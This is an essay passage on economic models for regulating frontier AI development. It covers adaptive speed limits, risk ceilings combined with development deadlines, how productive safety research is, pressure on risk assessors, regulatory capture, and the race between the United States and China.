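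The risk ceiling changes what a company gains from being careful. If A and B had equally good safeguards, A's stronger model would be more dangerous, so A would have to slow down first. To keep its lead, A would have to lower its risk as fast as it raised its capability. The nine-month lag has a milder effect, because by the time A can use its newest model for research, B will have had eight months to improve on an equivalent one.

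### A limit that follows what the regulator learns

Speed limits can make sense even without a race. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study one firm and a regulator who doesn't know whether a technology is good or bad. The firm and regulator can learn more by expanding the technology's use or by waiting. Expansion is risky because the firm can't reverse it, while waiting delays the benefits.

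In an invented example, the technology has a 70 per cent chance of being good. At full scale, society gains 10 units a year if it is good and loses 20 if it is bad. At half scale, both amounts halve. Everyone learns which it is after one year, but only if the firm has reached at least half scale by then. The firm receives all the gain but bears only half the loss. The table shows the expected totals over two years.

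| Scale in the first year | Society | Firm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 4 |
| Half | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Full | 2 | 8 |

The firm would go straight to full scale, but society does best if the firm starts at half scale and expands only after good news. A regulator can achieve this by capping the firm at half scale in the first year and raising the cap in the second year only if the technology turns out to be good.

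Koh and Sanguanmoo call this kind of rule an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, given what it knows so far. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not go above it.

They prove that this cap gives the best worst-case guarantee, whatever the firm privately learns. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing more than the regulator, and no rule can beat the regulator's own best choice. A firm that does know more may stay below the cap because it has seen bad news or wants to wait for more information. Since society suffers more from harm than the firm does, that reason for caution is at least as strong for society. Society therefore never does worse under the cap than it would with the regulator in charge.

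They also prove that the adaptive speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that a regulator never has reason to replace later, at least when the technology has a finite number of levels. This matters because companies change their behaviour less in response to a halt if they expect governments to abandon it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo reached a different answer in *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), where people learn only by developing the technology further. The best rule in that model is a fixed tax up to a hard quota, which can move as the regulator learns. A quota is much closer to a halting threshold than a speed limit is. The newer paper's case for limiting speed therefore depends on people learning as time passes, even without further development, as when a side effect takes a year to appear. The paper shows that its result also holds if time allows people to make the technology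 safer.

Their model assumes that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced and can enforce the cap perfectly. It also assumes that the firm agrees with society about which outcomes are good and is only more willing to take risks. The model includes no rival firms, and the firm can't choose how carefully to reach a given level. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a rush to each new cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

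### A ceiling and a deadline together

A government that imposed a risk ceiling would probably also want to promise that the country wouldn't lose its lead because of the delay. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks when a government can keep risk below the ceiling without losing the lead. The paper complements Gan's work on the prize for winning a race, but it represents the rival only as a fixed limit on delay.

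As in that work, the takeoff period, which here starts at the Automated Coder, lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows a further 12 months, so development may last up to 30 months. The ceiling is a monthly hazard of about 1.6 per cent for each of three companies, or 4.9 per cent for the industry.

Without any new safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times that ceiling. Safety research therefore has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times, since 2 to the power 5.8 is roughly 57. With all compute devoted to safety, Gan estimates that each halving takes 2.9 months, so the whole reduction takes about 17 months. More generally, it takes at least

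17.2 / a months,

where a is the true productivity of safety research as a fraction of Gan's estimate.

| Productivity (a) | Minimum time for the safety research | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | Yes |
| 0.69 | 25 months | Yes, but only just with the policy below |
| 0.57 | 30 months | Unknown, and impossible at anything lower |
| 0.5 | 34 months | No |

The minimum leaves no compute for development, so meeting it isn't enough. Gan's solution is for companies to put all their compute into safety research for 12 months, without advancing capabilities. They then follow the same development path they would have taken at full speed, one year late.

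Replaying the original path a year later takes a small share of a company's compute, because compute doubles every six months. If a company starts with 100 units and would have used 50 for capabilities research, it has 400 units a year later. It can then spend 50 units, an eighth of its total, on the replay and put the other seven eighths into safety. Every milestone arrives exactly 12 months late, which just meets the deadline.

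This policy holds the chance of catastrophe to 2 per cent at the estimated productivity of safety research, and to 8 per cent at a lower productivity of 0.69. Full-speed development carries a 75 per cent chance at the estimated productivity. That chance would be higher at 0.69, so comparing 8 per cent with 75 per cent slightly understates the policy's benefit.

Customers would get no service for 30 months, which Gan counts as a loss of 13 per cent of the value they would otherwise receive over five years. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as estimated, it could choose a version with 7.5 months of learning. Customers would then receive 39 per cent of compute during the replay and lose 4.1 per cent of the five-year value, but the chance of catastrophe would be 8 per cent instead of 2 per cent.

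These results depend on companies keeping to the original pace after the learning phase. If a company put half of its 400 units into capabilities research instead of an eighth, it would have four times the planned research compute and, in Gan's model, advance twice as fast. As a company's compute grows, the replay takes a smaller share of it, but the company could also gain more speed by cheating.

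### How productive is safety research?

Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. Gan estimates the 2.9 months from the AI Futures Project's judgement that regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent, treating the regulation as a 12-month pause. That judgement is a guess about a situation that has never occurred.

The initial danger is just as uncertain. If the final model's hazard were a fifth as large and the ceiling stayed the same, companies would need only about ten months of safety research.

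Learning first also depends on early safety work remaining useful for later models. Methods for monitoring a model through its written reasoning, for example, might stop working on a successor that reasons differently. If half of the knowledge became obsolete as capabilities rose, learning first would no longer work even at the estimated productivity.

The AI Futures Project wants most of the extra time from a slowdown to come late in the process, when smarter AI systems can help with safety research. In Gan's basic scenario, an immediate 12-month pause with extra safety research is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. If stronger models make safety research three times as productive and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, it is best to start the pause after about nine months. But waiting helps only slightly, lowering the chance of catastrophe to 27 per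 cent, compared with 30 per cent for an immediate pause.

Slowing down can increase the danger. Some of the danger comes from operating a model, so a slower company is exposed to each dangerous level for longer. If safety research produced nothing, minimum compute shares would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a lag on research models would raise it by 16.8 points. Gan also tested the rules under ten assumptions about how safety research works, with each rule set to add about a year of delay.

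| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 15 to 71 lower |
| Pause with more safety research | 21 to 68 lower |
| Lag on research models | From 12 higher to 36 lower |
| Risk ceiling | From 24 higher to 74 lower |

The risk ceiling's results vary the most, although it is the only rule aimed directly at risk. It slows companies late, when the current model is already dangerous and less development remains for new safety knowledge to make safer. Rules that move compute into safety research early work more consistently. The ceiling also guarantees little by itself, because an industry that stayed at the limit for all 30 months would have a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe.

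A regulator also has to decide whether to accept more risk or a longer delay if safety research is less productive than estimated. Setting compute shares keeps the dates fixed, so the risk rises. Under a ceiling on monthly risk, the delay grows instead, to 25 months if research is half as productive as estimated and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A government that feared losing its lead might then abandon the ceiling when the danger was greatest.

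### Pressure on the assessors

Companies would try to persuade assessors that their models were safe, as the AI Futures Project acknowledges. If the estimates were averaged, the assessor with the highest one would be an obvious target. Suppose five assessors estimated the monthly risk at 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.2 and 3.8 per cent. The average would be 1.4 and the company would fail, but it could pass by persuading the last assessor to lower their estimate to 1.7. A median would be harder to change by persuading one assessor, but it would be 0.9 from the start, so the company would pass however high the last estimate was.

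The AI Futures Project proposes starting with simpler rules and introducing risk assessments as the assessors become more competent. Auditors need much less judgement to check whether 70 per cent of a company's chips serve customers than to estimate the chance of losing control of AI. The government could also keep a minimum safety share alongside the ceiling, so that a favourable assessment wouldn't release a company from all restraint. Neither policy fixes measurement error, but both reduce what a company can gain from a friendly assessor.

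### Power in the regulator's hands

A regulator that decides whether companies may train their next models could use a risk assessment to punish a company the government disliked, and the company would find it hard to prove bias. The AI Futures Project considers this a serious weakness of risk ceilings. It prefers compute shares in this respect because they apply to every frontier company equally, and a secret exemption would be easier to expose.

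Companies might also use the regulator against their competitors. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of trying to get rules written in its favour. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of sight, whereas the AI debate is open and much of the public distrusts the industry. His argument is a reason to doubt the accusation, but public attention might fade once an agency begins routine work.

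Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress, a policy think tank, expect that a serious AI emergency would create strong pressure for hasty and possibly draconian laws, so refusing to prepare rules wouldn't necessarily limit government power. They cite a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would also prevent useful applications. They want the government to use carefully set thresholds to define in advance which kinds of automated research are dangerous, and to shift resources from that research to safety and practical uses. People who expect automation to stall could accept such thresholds because they don't expect companies to reach them.

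### Rivals abroad

An American speed limit wouldn't bind Chinese companies. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, since it would have fewer American models and methods to copy. The United States could go slowly during that year and speed up again if China came close. Its lead might even grow if it also improved its security, because Chinese spies could otherwise steal each new model soon after it was finished.

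This reply supports a delay of about a year, which may be too short. In Gan's scenario, a year is enough only if safety research is at least 57%, or perhaps 69%, as productive as estimated. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, also argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. Lifland thinks this probably requires an international agreement and criticises Amodei for implying that domestic rules could be enough.

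Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. Amodei opposes a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Under either approach, if a limit ended whenever a rival came close, developers would race through the final stretch of development.
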